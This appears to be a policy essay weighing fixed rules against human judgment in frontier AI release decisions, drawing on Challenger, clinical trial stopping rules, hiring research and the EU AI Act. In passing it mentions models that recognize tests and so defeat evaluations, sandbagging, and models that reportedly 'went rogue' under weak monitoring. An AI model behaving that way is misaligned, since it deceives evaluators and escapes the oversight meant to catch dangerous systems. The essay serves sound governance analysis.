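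Adopting a rule can also mean giving up a chance to learn. A law that requires a particular safeguard may be hard to amend when engineers find a better one. According to Koessler and colleagues, risk thresholds avoid locking in premature safety measures, since the acceptable level of risk can stay the same while the ways of achieving it improve. So Arrow and Fisher's reasoning applies to the legislature as well as the developer. It favors rules that are easy to revise while evidence is still arriving, although such rules are also easier to weaken.

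### Very small probabilities

Waiting usually ends with somebody concluding that a catastrophe is now unlikely enough to go ahead. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a reason to distrust such conclusions when the probability is very small. If a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the argument's being sound. The overall probability is

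P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in 1,000. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

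The chance that the report is flawed is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers don't warrant retraction.

One of their examples is a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared that it might produce a strange form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same matter. The analysis put the probability below two in a billion per year. It involved about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere, which is far larger than two in a billion.

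The argument had a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived, so our survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this only after the accelerator had been running for five years. After correcting for it, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The mistake therefore made no practical difference, but the people who switched the accelerator on could not have known it would be harmless.

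Physicists have given even smaller figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. It is hard to imagine an argument reliable enough to justify that number.

A flawed argument could be wrong in either direction, but when its estimate is already close to zero, almost any correction will raise it. One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to. For frontier models, there are at least some plausible routes to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

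The chance that an analysis is flawed can change a decision about a model. Suppose an evaluation puts the chance that a model is dangerous at one in 100,000, but if the evaluation is flawed, the chance is 1%, as for new models in general. With a harm of 1,000, the expected harm is as follows.

| Chance that the evaluation is flawed | Overall chance of danger | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.01 |
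| 1% | 0.011% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.101% | 1.01 |

Releasing a safe model is worth 1, so the developer should release the model in the first two cases. In the last case, withholding it is only slightly better. At a 10% chance of a flaw, the level of danger the evaluation found barely matters, because nearly all the expected harm comes from the chance that the evaluation is wrong. If the harm were 10, the expected harm would be only about 0.01 even in the last case, which is too small to worry about.

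A 10% failure rate is more plausible if a model can recognize tests, though nobody knows the true figure. This is a serious problem for reviewers who want to release a model because it looks very safe. They may also accept a reassuring analysis more readily if they were hoping for one, a tendency Ord and colleagues mention among the causes of flawed scientific models.

But rules can also depend on doubtful estimates. In the British nuclear industry, according to Koessler and colleagues, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A similar limit for AI models would be a rule, but applying it would require the estimates that Ord and colleagues distrust. Koessler and colleagues warn that such a limit could also encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. Reviewers applying a capability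 threshold don't need such an estimate, but the people who drafted the threshold still had to work out which abilities are dangerous, and they could have been wrong.

When a catastrophe can happen only once, repeating one mistake in every case can be less dangerous than making separate mistakes in a few. Suppose each analysis or rule has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw gives each model it covers an even chance of causing a catastrophe. If ten models are analyzed separately, the total chance of catastrophe is about 0.5%. If one rule covers all ten, the chance is only 0.1%, because the mistakes all occur together. This advantage would be smaller in practice, since a committee that judges each model separately but uses the same tests will also repeat its mistakes.

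Independent arguments help more. A later analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could produce dangerous black holes gave three arguments for safety. The first was that any such black holes would evaporate at once. The second was that if they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, in which case similar ones produced by cosmic rays would already have damaged the Earth. The third was that even if both of these arguments were wrong, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues think the three arguments together are much stronger than any one alone, though they still wanted more work on the chance that all three were wrong.

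In the example, adding a second independent evaluation with a 10% chance of being flawed would leave a 1% chance that both are flawed and reduce the expected harm from 1.01 to 0.11. But the second evaluation adds nothing if both fail whenever the model recognizes a test. Ord and colleagues also suggest having one team assess the risk and another try to show that it is real, with each team criticizing the other's work.

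A good committee could insist on all this without a rule, but one that wants to release the model has an incentive to stop after the first reassuring result. That is a reason to fix the number and kind of evaluations beforehand. Such a rule would govern how people gather evidence, and it could leave open how dangerous a model has to be before they withhold it.

### Dangers that the drafters did not foresee

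In the comparison of error rates, the rule did better than the biased reviewers when the stakes were high because it missed half as many dangerous models. It could easily lose that advantage. Posner calls it a serious problem that rules exclude factors whose significance nobody realized when the rules were written. If a new model is dangerous in a way the rule does not test for, the rule will let it through.

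In the next table, the harm stays at 1,000 and the rule's false-alarm rate at 20%, and only the rule's miss rate changes. For comparison, unbiased judgment loses 0.55 and biased judgment loses 2.01.

| Rule's miss rate | Loss | Harm above which the rule beats biased judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.40 | 105 |
| 10% | 1.20 | 188 |
| 15% | 1.70 | 376 |
| 19% | 2.10 | 1,881 |
| 30% | 3.20 | None |

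A rule that misses 2% of dangerous models is better than even the unbiased reviewers. A rule that misses 20% or more is worse than the biased reviewers at every level of harm. When the rule misses 30%, its disadvantage grows with the level of harm, because each additional miss does more damage.

If some dangerous models are dangerous in an unforeseen way, the rule misses all of these and, as before, 10% of the others. The biased reviewers catch 40% of the unforeseen cases, perhaps because they notice something odd in the results. They do better than the rule once unforeseen cases make up about 16% of dangerous models. Higher stakes barely help the rule, because they never raise this threshold above 20%.

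OpenAI's reviewers did something similar when they withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for faults outside the framework's tracked categories. But people deciding at the time can also miss what the planners missed. Ord and colleagues describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which the designers expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were experts who knew the stakes, and more discretion on the day would not have helped them.

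If the reviewers catch none of the unforeseen cases either, the rule keeps its advantage at high stakes, although both do much worse than before. When half of dangerous models are unforeseen cases and the harm is 1,000, the rule loses 5.70 and the biased reviewers lose 6.01. Withholding every model still loses only 0.99, because it does not depend on anyone recognizing the danger. But a developer would have to give up 99 safe models to stop one dangerous one, and keep doing so while its rivals released theirs.

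## Preset criteria and judgment in launches, trials and hiring

Frontier developers have made too few decisions to show how often reviewers catch a danger that a rule misses. Space launches, clinical trials and hiring provide better evidence. In each, people set criteria in advance, learned more later, and had some freedom to depart from the criteria.

### Challenger and the 53-degree recommendation

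The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven of its crew. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, traced the accident to a joint in the right solid rocket motor, where two rubber O-rings failed to keep hot gas from escaping.

On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the motors, heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F overnight. Cold rubber is stiff, so they feared that the O-rings would seal too slowly when the motor fired. That evening they held a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

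On that earlier flight, in January 1985, hot gas had got past an O-ring and turned the grease behind it black. Thiokol had then tested whether O-rings stayed in contact with the metal as a joint opened. At 100°F an O-ring stayed in contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. Other evidence made the link to cold less clear. Soot had got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, and O-rings had sealed in two tests at 30°F, though not in a real joint. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, admitted that he could not quantify the danger.

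Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, rejected Thiokol's reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's staff then left the call for half an hour to confer. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favor of launching. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol returned to the call and recommended the launch.

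The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason said NASA's comments had made little difference to him, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. But Hardy's promise had in effect given Thiokol a veto, so anyone at NASA who wanted to launch only had to persuade Thiokol, which depended on NASA for business.

### What the written criteria required

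The managers had no rule against launching below 53°F, but several written criteria had some bearing on the launch.

| Criterion | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Launch temperature limit of 31°F** | It did not cover the temperature of the joints, and Mulloy saw no violation. |
| **Motor qualified for 40–90°F** | Mulloy applied this range to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. |
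| **Constraint on launching after O-ring damage in a nozzle joint** | Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. A database wrongly listed the problem as closed, and there was no record of a waiver for Challenger. |
| **Weather where ships would recover the boosters** | It was outside the limits, but this criterion was only advisory, and the program manager went ahead. |
| **Surface temperature of the boosters** | There was no criterion, so the crew inspecting for ice did not report a reading of about 8°F on the right booster. |

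Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, called Mulloy's reading of the qualification range "asinine". The propellant was so massive and insulated so well that several hours of extreme cold would lower its average temperature by only a few degrees. The O-rings could therefore be far below 40°F while the motor officially remained within its range.

Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He was right that 53°F was not a rule for this flight in Kaplow's terms, because the engineers chose the figure after seeing the forecast. If NASA had adopted the figure earlier, it would have been a rule, and it would have stopped the launch. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched if the criteria had required at least 53°F.

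NASA could have adopted such a limit months earlier, because most of the evidence was already available. The damaging cold flight had taken place a year before, and Thiokol had sent NASA its test results in August. The only new evidence was the weather forecast, which NASA needed to check whether a launch would comply with a limit but not to decide what the limit should be.

A careful study would also have produced a better limit. On the night before the launch, managers compared only the flights on which O-rings had suffered heat damage, and saw no pattern by temperature. The Commission included the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but only three incidents in the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300. This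 figure slightly overstates the case, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the results. Even so, the 53°F limit, which was simply the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown and survived, looks too low.

### Waiving a limit until it means nothing

NASA's other limits had been loosening for years. The designers of the joint expected no erosion of the O-rings. By 1984, NASA accepted some erosion because its analysts predicted a loss of at most 0.090 inches, and an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test. In later tests, O-rings sealed with as much as 0.125 inches missing. On a flight in April 1985, an O-ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and apparently never sealed.

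Mulloy responded by imposing the launch constraint in the table, then waived it for every later flight. He explained that a constraint meant only that reviewers had to address the problem before each flight and check that it was still within their experience. NASA's procedures required him to report constraints to the next level of management, but officials there apparently did not know about this one.

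Korobkin observes that a rule with frequent, unpredictable exceptions comes to resemble a standard. These exceptions were predictable, so the constraint had become weaker than a standard, a formality that always ended in permission to fly. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one turn seems to justify taking another.

Challenger is a single case, and people study it because it ended in disaster. There is no comparable record of launches where managers overruled worried engineers and turned out to be right. The case also differs from a frontier release in ways that make the managers' choice harder to defend. The engineers had identified the exact part that might fail, and Thiokol at first suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. Reviewers of a frontier model may have a much vaguer worry, and resolving it may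 take months.

### Stopping boundaries in clinical trials

Stopping a clinical trial as soon as the treatment seems to work makes a false positive more likely, though researchers are often tempted to do this when they look at results as they come in. If the treatment has no effect and they use the usual 5% significance level, they will wrongly find an effect 5% of the time if they test the results once, and about 14% of the time if they test five times at equal intervals and stop at the first positive result.

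Statisticians solve this by planning the interim analyses, or "looks", and setting a stopping boundary for each before the trial begins. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed boundaries that start out very strict and relax as the data accumulate. Let *z* be the difference between the treatment groups divided by its standard error. With *K* equally spaced looks, the researchers may stop at look *k* if the size of *z* is at least

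*C* × √(*K*/*k*),

where *C* is a constant that keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. For five looks, *C* is about 2.04.

| Look | Share of the data | *z* needed to stop | Equivalent significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The option to stop early only slightly raises the *z* needed in a trial that runs to the end, from 1.96 with a single analysis to 2.04.

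In many large trials, an independent data monitoring committee reviews the interim results for each group and recommends whether to continue. Its members are usually doctors and statisticians who have no part in running the trial. The committee generally treats the preset stopping boundary as strong guidance, since it may also have to consider side effects or results from other trials.

In the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which began in 1978, the committee kept to its stopping boundary. The trial compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 people who had recently had a heart attack, with seven planned looks at the data and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. At the second look, in October 1979, *z* was 2.24. That would have been significant in a single analysis, but the boundary was about 3.86, and the trial continued. At the fifth look, *z* was 2.34, just short of the boundary of 2.44.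 At the sixth, in October 1981, it was 2.82 against a boundary of 2.23. The committee recommended stopping, and the trial ended about nine months early. By then, 9.8% of the patients on the placebo had died, compared with 7.2% of those on propranolol.

The drug worked, so some people in the placebo group probably died because the trial did not stop in 1979. But early results as strong as those often weaken as more data come in, and stopping then might have left doctors unconvinced by a treatment that could save many more lives. The trial's designers had already settled how strong the evidence needed to be, so the committee did not have to weigh these risks again at every meeting with a promising result in front of it.

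The US Food and Drug Administration also recommends that the company sponsoring a trial not see interim comparisons between the treatment groups, both in its 2006 guidance and in a 2024 draft meant to replace it. Only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports should normally see them. A sponsor that knew the results might change the trial to favor its drug, and doctors who knew them might stop enrolling patients.

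A frontier developer is in the opposite position, since it sees its own test results before anyone else does. Its evidence is also much less orderly. A trial measures the same outcome in thousands of similar patients, so a statistician can calculate how often results would cross the boundary by chance alone. Nobody can calculate that for tests that a model might recognize as tests. As in a trial, though, anyone who takes several chances to get the result they want needs a stricter pass mark for each.

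### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Trial committees mostly follow their boundaries, so they provide little evidence about what happens when people often depart from preset criteria. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied such departures in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018). Their data came from 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, which workers often leave within months. The firms introduced a test that rated applicants green (most promising), yellow or red, but let managers hire whomever they liked.

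The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the economists could compare workers hired with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. To find out whether managers' judgment improved on the test's ratings, the economists then measured how often each manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one.

Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires one green and one yellow has passed over two greens for a yellow, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would pass over three greens for each yellow, which makes six exceptions, the maximum. The manager's exception rate is therefore two out of six. Dividing by the maximum adjusts for differences in how many exceptions each group of applicants makes possible.

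Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with job tenures roughly 5% shorter. We would expect the opposite if managers made exceptions because they had useful information the test missed. When managers passed over a green applicant but hired that person later, the worker tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired first.

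Hoffman and colleagues also had data on output for some of the workers, and found no sign that managers who made exceptions were giving up staying power to get more productive hires. Their results suggest that managers were often biased or mistaken, and that these firms would have done better to give them less discretion. The results don't show that every exception was a mistake, and a manager who overruled the test only for very good reasons might still have improved on it.

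The managers' bias may have come from liking certain candidates or trusting their own interview impressions too much, rather than from money. Removing a safety committee's financial stake in a launch would not prevent that kind of error.

### Equations and experts

Psychologists have compared judgment with formulas for decades, across far more kinds of decisions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of combining information about a case. The clinical method relies on informal human judgment, including discussion at a case conference, while the mechanical method uses a fixed procedure such as an equation. A safety committee that discusses a model's test results and then votes is using the clinical method, even if the results are highly technical.

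The comparison is about how people combine information, not how they collect it. An equation can include an interviewer's rating or a doctor's observation, but it fixes the weight of each in advance, which makes it a rule in Kaplow's sense.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies that compared clinical judgment with mechanical prediction on questions of human health and behavior. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Judgment did about as well or better in the other 53–67%, but was substantially better in only 6–16%.

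So judgment usually did about as well as formulas, and formulas don't always win. But a tie is weak support for judgment if the formula is cheaper, gives the same answer every time and lets outsiders check the result. The average also doesn't show which method misses more of the rare disasters.

### Cases without precedent

The main objection to applying these studies to frontier AI is that they concern repeated predictions with known outcomes. Firms have records of thousands of workers who stayed or left, and hospitals have records of thousands of patients who recovered or died, so researchers can fit an equation to them. No such records exist for models that cause catastrophes, so the success of hiring tests is weak evidence that a rule could recognize a dangerous model.

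This is a good reason not to claim that a formula would be 10% more accurate for frontier models, or have any other particular advantage. It is a much weaker argument for judgment, because people also learn from outcomes, and a committee that has never seen a catastrophe lacks the same evidence about what comes before one that a formula would need. The lack of precedent makes both methods less reliable, and we can't infer from it which is affected more.

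A formula can also work without a large record of outcomes. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that equations giving each factor equal weight often predicted better than experts. The people designing these equations only had to know which factors mattered and whether each made the outcome more or less likely. Formulas do better partly because they are consistent, while people weigh the same evidence differently from one day to the next. This advantage should carry over to a new field, as long as the designers have picked the right factors.

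The objection to preset criteria is strongest when a danger is unprecedented. In Paul Meehl's 1954 example, an equation might predict very accurately whether a man will go to the cinema on a given night, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. An unprecedented danger may likewise be missing from the criteria, and only people can notice something that nobody thought to include.

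However, people who are free to make exceptions tend to make too many. The hiring managers presumably thought they had good reasons for theirs. A broken leg justifies an exception because it is easy to verify and nearly conclusive, but a manager's favorable impression of an applicant is neither.

The Thiokol engineers' concern about cold O-rings was outside the launch criteria. It rested on physical evidence that others could examine, but the engineers could not show that the joint would fail. Acting on the concern would have meant a short delay, while going ahead risked seven lives. Departing from the criteria to be more cautious could reasonably require less proof than departing from them to take more risk, but NASA's managers treated the engineers' concern as though it needed more.

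### Who had to prove what

Lund later told the Commission that NASA had always made Thiokol show that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, the roles changed without his noticing, and Thiokol tried to prove that the motor would not work but could not. Boisjoly and a colleague had the same impression.

Something similar happened the next morning over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because nobody knew where the ice would go when the engines fired. NASA's managers did not take this as advice against launching. The ice did not cause the accident. The Commission agreed that Rockwell's position was ambiguous, but criticized NASA for appearing to require proof of danger instead of proof of safety.

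When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof can settle the decision by itself. Suppose reviewers put the chance of disaster at 10%. If they may stop a launch only when disaster is more likely than not, they have to let it go ahead. If they may approve it only when the chance is below 1%, they have to stop it. Better evidence might move their estimate to 5% or 20%, but the decision would stay the same under either rule.

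Clinical trials settle this question in writing. A new treatment does not get the benefit of the doubt, and the stopping boundary sets how much evidence is needed to overcome that presumption at each interim analysis. NASA also normally required proof of readiness, but mostly by custom, and a few forceful objections reversed the requirement in one evening. Lund did not recognize the change until days later.

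### Independence and the record of exceptions

Independent reviewers would probably have resisted that reversal better than Thiokol's managers did. The Commission recommended a safety office independent of NASA's programs that reported directly to the agency's head. But several officials with the authority to stop the launch were not involved in the argument between Thiokol and Marshall, and they did nothing because nobody told them about it. In the delegation model, an unbiased outsider who has only the developer's word can make worse decisions than the biased developer. A trial committee avoids this problem because its own statisticians give it the interim results, so it doesn't have to rely on the sponsor's account.

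NASA's *Report to the President* (1986) describes how the agency canceled all existing waivers for its most critical parts, so each team had to justify any waiver it still wanted. Items that failed this review would need a new design. NASA also assigned a team led by astronaut Robert Crippen to standardize how managers imposed and removed launch constraints and to set requirements for documenting prelaunch meetings. Under such a system, a manager could still depart from a limit, but not by carrying an old waiver over from one flight to the next.

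Good records also help show whether departures from preset criteria are wise. Hoffman and colleagues could judge the managers' exceptions only because the firms had kept every applicant's rating, including those of rejected applicants. Under 1998 international guidance on trial statistics, monitoring committees should keep records of their meetings and the interim results, and make them available for review once the trial is complete. NASA's managers, by contrast, had data on both damaged and undamaged flights but looked only at the damaged ones. A firm that recorded only its successful exceptions would make the reverse mistake and overrate its managers' judgment.

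## Combining fixed rules with judgment

After the Challenger accident, NASA tightened the procedure for waiving a limit but still left managers to judge whether a particular waiver was safe. Developers and lawmakers can divide decisions about frontier AI in the same way, settling some parts in advance and leaving others until there is a model to examine.

### Seven parts of a decision

A policy on frontier models has to specify who decides, which tests to run, what result triggers action, what to do if the evidence is unclear, which safeguards to apply, when to allow exceptions, and how to revise the policy. The table shows whether each consideration favors a rule or judgment.

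| Part | Recurrence | Late evidence | Bias | Stakes | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Rule | Little effect | Rule | Rule | Rule |
| **Tests** | Rule | Judgment | Rule | Rule | Fixed minimum, freedom to add |
| **Triggering result** | Rule for known dangers | Judgment for new ones | Rule | Whichever misses less | Fixed trigger, freedom to act below it |
| **Default if unclear** | Rule | Little effect | Rule | Rule | Rule |
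| **Safeguards** | Rule | Judgment | Rule | Rule | Fixed minimum, judged adequacy |
| **Exceptions** | Judgment | Judgment | Rule | Rule for riskier ones | Fixed burden of proof, judged case |
| **Revision** | Rule | Judgment | Rule | Rule for loosening | Fixed procedure, judged content |

The question of who decides comes up at every launch, and a test result seldom changes the right answer. If executives choose the reviewers after seeing the scores, they can choose people who will approve. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that two employees warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring during testing months before the company's models went rogue, and that the executives ignored them. A rule giving a named person the power to stop a test would have made that person decide whether to stop it, though it would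 not have guaranteed a better decision.

The default for unclear evidence is also easy to set in advance. It applies only when late evidence hasn't settled the matter, which leaves the developer to choose which mistake to risk. People will make that choice more honestly before they have a finished model ready to sell.

Tests need more flexibility, because old ones saturate and models acquire new uses. An extra test can count against release no matter when it is proposed, but it should count in favor only if the developer named it before running it. Otherwise the developer could keep adding tests until one gave the result it wanted.

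A fixed trigger works best for dangers that people already know how to measure. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of danger in its tracked categories. At High, a model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and at Critical it needs them during development too. To be tracked, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Requiring a danger to be measurable makes sense for a rule, but it excludes dangers that nobody can measure yet. OpenAI put sandbagging and long-range autonomy in a separate list of research categories, which lack mature tests. Reviewers need the power to stop a model over dangers like these, even if it hasn't reached either level in a tracked category.

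The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves people to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Some safeguards are now familiar enough to require outright. OpenAI said in November 2026 that frontier training should take place with no live internet access. It also built a system that, according to IT之家, can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. A rule could set the time limit and let companies choose how to meet it, so that they could replace the system with a better one.

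If the same exception keeps coming up, the drafters should put it in the rule. The exceptions that remain will be unusual and hard to specify in advance, but the drafters can still specify who must approve an exception and how much proof the approver needs. An exception that allows a release should require more proof than one that delays it.

Revisions to a safety policy need a fixed procedure mainly so that people notice them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a later revision removed this promise, and that the main version history did not explicitly mention the removal, although a linked document did. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The change may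 have been reasonable, but readers shouldn't have to compare documents to find it. A rule could require the company to list every commitment it has loosened, with reasons, before a new version takes effect.

### Principles and rules in regulation

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also recommends choosing between rules and principles separately for each requirement. It contrasts specific rules with high-level principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". This distinction is mainly about how specific a requirement is, while Kaplow's is about when somebody settles its content. The two distinctions usually coincide, because a company has to interpret a principle when it acts, and the regulator then checks whether the company's behavior was consistent with it. They differ in that the company interprets the requirement first.

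Their framework addresses how specific each requirement should be at most and who should specify it. A legislature, a regulator and a standard-setting body can each add detail. For example, a law might require developers to contain models during training, a regulation might forbid live internet access, and a technical standard might explain how to test the network. In the EU, a company that follows an officially recognized standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume it has complied with the law behind the standard. This is a presumptive rule in the company's favor.

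Rules work better when people need certainty or when a regulator needs to check compliance cheaply. But they go out of date, and companies may look for loopholes, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests. Principles last longer and give companies a reason to invent better safeguards. But they cost more to enforce and leave more room for arbitrary decisions. Principles are most useful when the regulator doesn't know which behavior would achieve its aim.

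Regulation can become less specific over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants. From the 1990s they moved toward principles, because the requirements had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island and many people thought them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues caution that AI regulators started with less expertise than the industry, whereas nuclear regulators started with more because the military had developed the technology.

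Schuett and colleagues applied the framework to nine safety practices, from model evaluations to controls on training data. They recommended that governments start by mandating high-level principles, with rules for some requirements. They also recommended that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and that governments urgently build up their own expertise. They thought regulation should then probably become more rule-based.

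These recommendations depend on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if the assumptions are wrong. Events since 2024 have affected the assumptions in different ways.

| Assumption in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Risks are poorly understood and change quickly** | Still true, as the Hugging Face breach showed |
| **Many safety practices are new** | Less true of containment and monitoring, still true of alignment |
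| **Developers are best placed to invent safety practices** | Probably still true |
| **Developers' incentives differ from the public's** | Still true, with much more money at stake |
| **Regulators lack expertise and access** | Largely still true |
| **Regulators can assess practices better than they can write detailed rules** | Untested for the most part |
| **Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty** | Truer, since the leading companies are far richer |

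On balance, this supports more rules for containment and monitoring, but not for judging whether a model's alignment is good enough. The larger problem is that governments adopted only part of the advice. They left most of the content to developers without providing the close oversight that was supposed to go with it, so companies can interpret the principles at their own discretion.

Developers may fill in some of the detail themselves. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Its standards would provide the most detailed of the three levels before American lawmakers have written much of the two above it.

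### One ambiguous model under four designs

Suppose a developer has a cyber threshold for models that can break into hardened systems without human help. A new model breaks into three of 20 test systems alone and seven more with hints, and its written reasoning suggests it sometimes recognized the test. Reviewers think there is a 30% chance it is dangerous. The three options have the following invented values.

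| | Model is safe | Model is dangerous | Expected value at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General release** | 1 | −20 | −5.3 |
| **Release to vetted customers** | 0.6 | −1 | 0.12 |
| **Withhold** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these values, general release is best if the chance of danger is below about 2%, and withholding is best above 37.5%. In between, the developer should release the model only to vetted customers.

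**A presumptive rule** might forbid general release unless the developer shows that the chance of danger is below 2%. Suppose the developer can run more tests, each of which flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One clean result would reduce the chance of danger from 30% to 4.5%, which is still too high. Two independent clean results would reduce it to 0.5%, which would allow general release. If the results are mixed, the chance is still 30% and the model goes to vetted customers. If both tests flag the model, the chance rises to 97% and the developer withholds it. Averaged over these results, the arrangement is worth 0.53, before subtracting the loss from delay.

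As before, the rule has to limit which tests count. If a developer could run five tests and report any two clean results, a dangerous model's chance of passing would rise from 1% to about 8%.

**Discretion under a fixed ceiling** lets the developer be more cautious than the rule, but not less. Suppose every new flagship model goes only to vetted customers for three months, whatever its scores. A developer eager to sell would choose vetted release, worth 0.12. But the ceiling would also allow vetted release if the chance of danger were 60%, when the model should stay inside the company. Someone would also still have to decide on general release when the three months end.

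**A rule could fix the procedure and leave the decision to judgment.** It could require an outside test, a written case against release and recorded reasons, then let a committee decide. A careful committee would release the model only to vetted customers. One that wanted a bigger launch could stress that the model broke into only three systems on its own, put the chance of danger at 1%, and choose general release. Both would have followed the procedure, though the second would have left a record that people could later use to hold it accountable.

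**Judgment by an independent body** depends on what the body can find out. If it has only the developer's results, it will also estimate 30% and choose vetted release. If it can run one test of its own, it will allow vetted release after a clean result and otherwise withhold the model, which is worth 0.35 on average. With two tests, it could do as well as the presumptive rule.

| Design | Result for this model | Average value |
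|---|---|---|
| **Presumptive rule, two tests** | General release, vetted release or withheld, depending on the tests | 0.53 |
| **Fixed ceiling** | Vetted release | 0.12 |
| **Fixed procedure** | Vetted or general release, depending on the committee | 0.12 or −5.3 |
| **Independent body, one test** | Vetted release or withheld | 0.35 |
| **Independent body, no tests** | Vetted release | 0.12 |

Most of the difference comes from the extra tests, so it does not show that a presumptive rule is always better than an independent body. A biased committee could also order two tests, but it has little reason to if it can already approve the launch. The burden of proof gives the developer a reason to run them, because the model remains available only to vetted customers until the evidence improves.

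The designs also combine well. A ceiling could apply to every flagship model until an independent body reported two clean tests. The developer could not choose the tests or avoid the ceiling by declaring its model harmless.

### What the laws fix

No current law combines all of these features, though the EU comes closest. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign it define in advance tiers of risk and criteria for accepting them, and go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. They must normally use independent outside evaluators, except when a model is similarly safe to one already assessed. This exception is a sensible use of precedent, but the company has an interest in finding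 its models similar.

The EU leaves the initial decision to the developer, but the European Commission can review the developer's judgment. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its recall.

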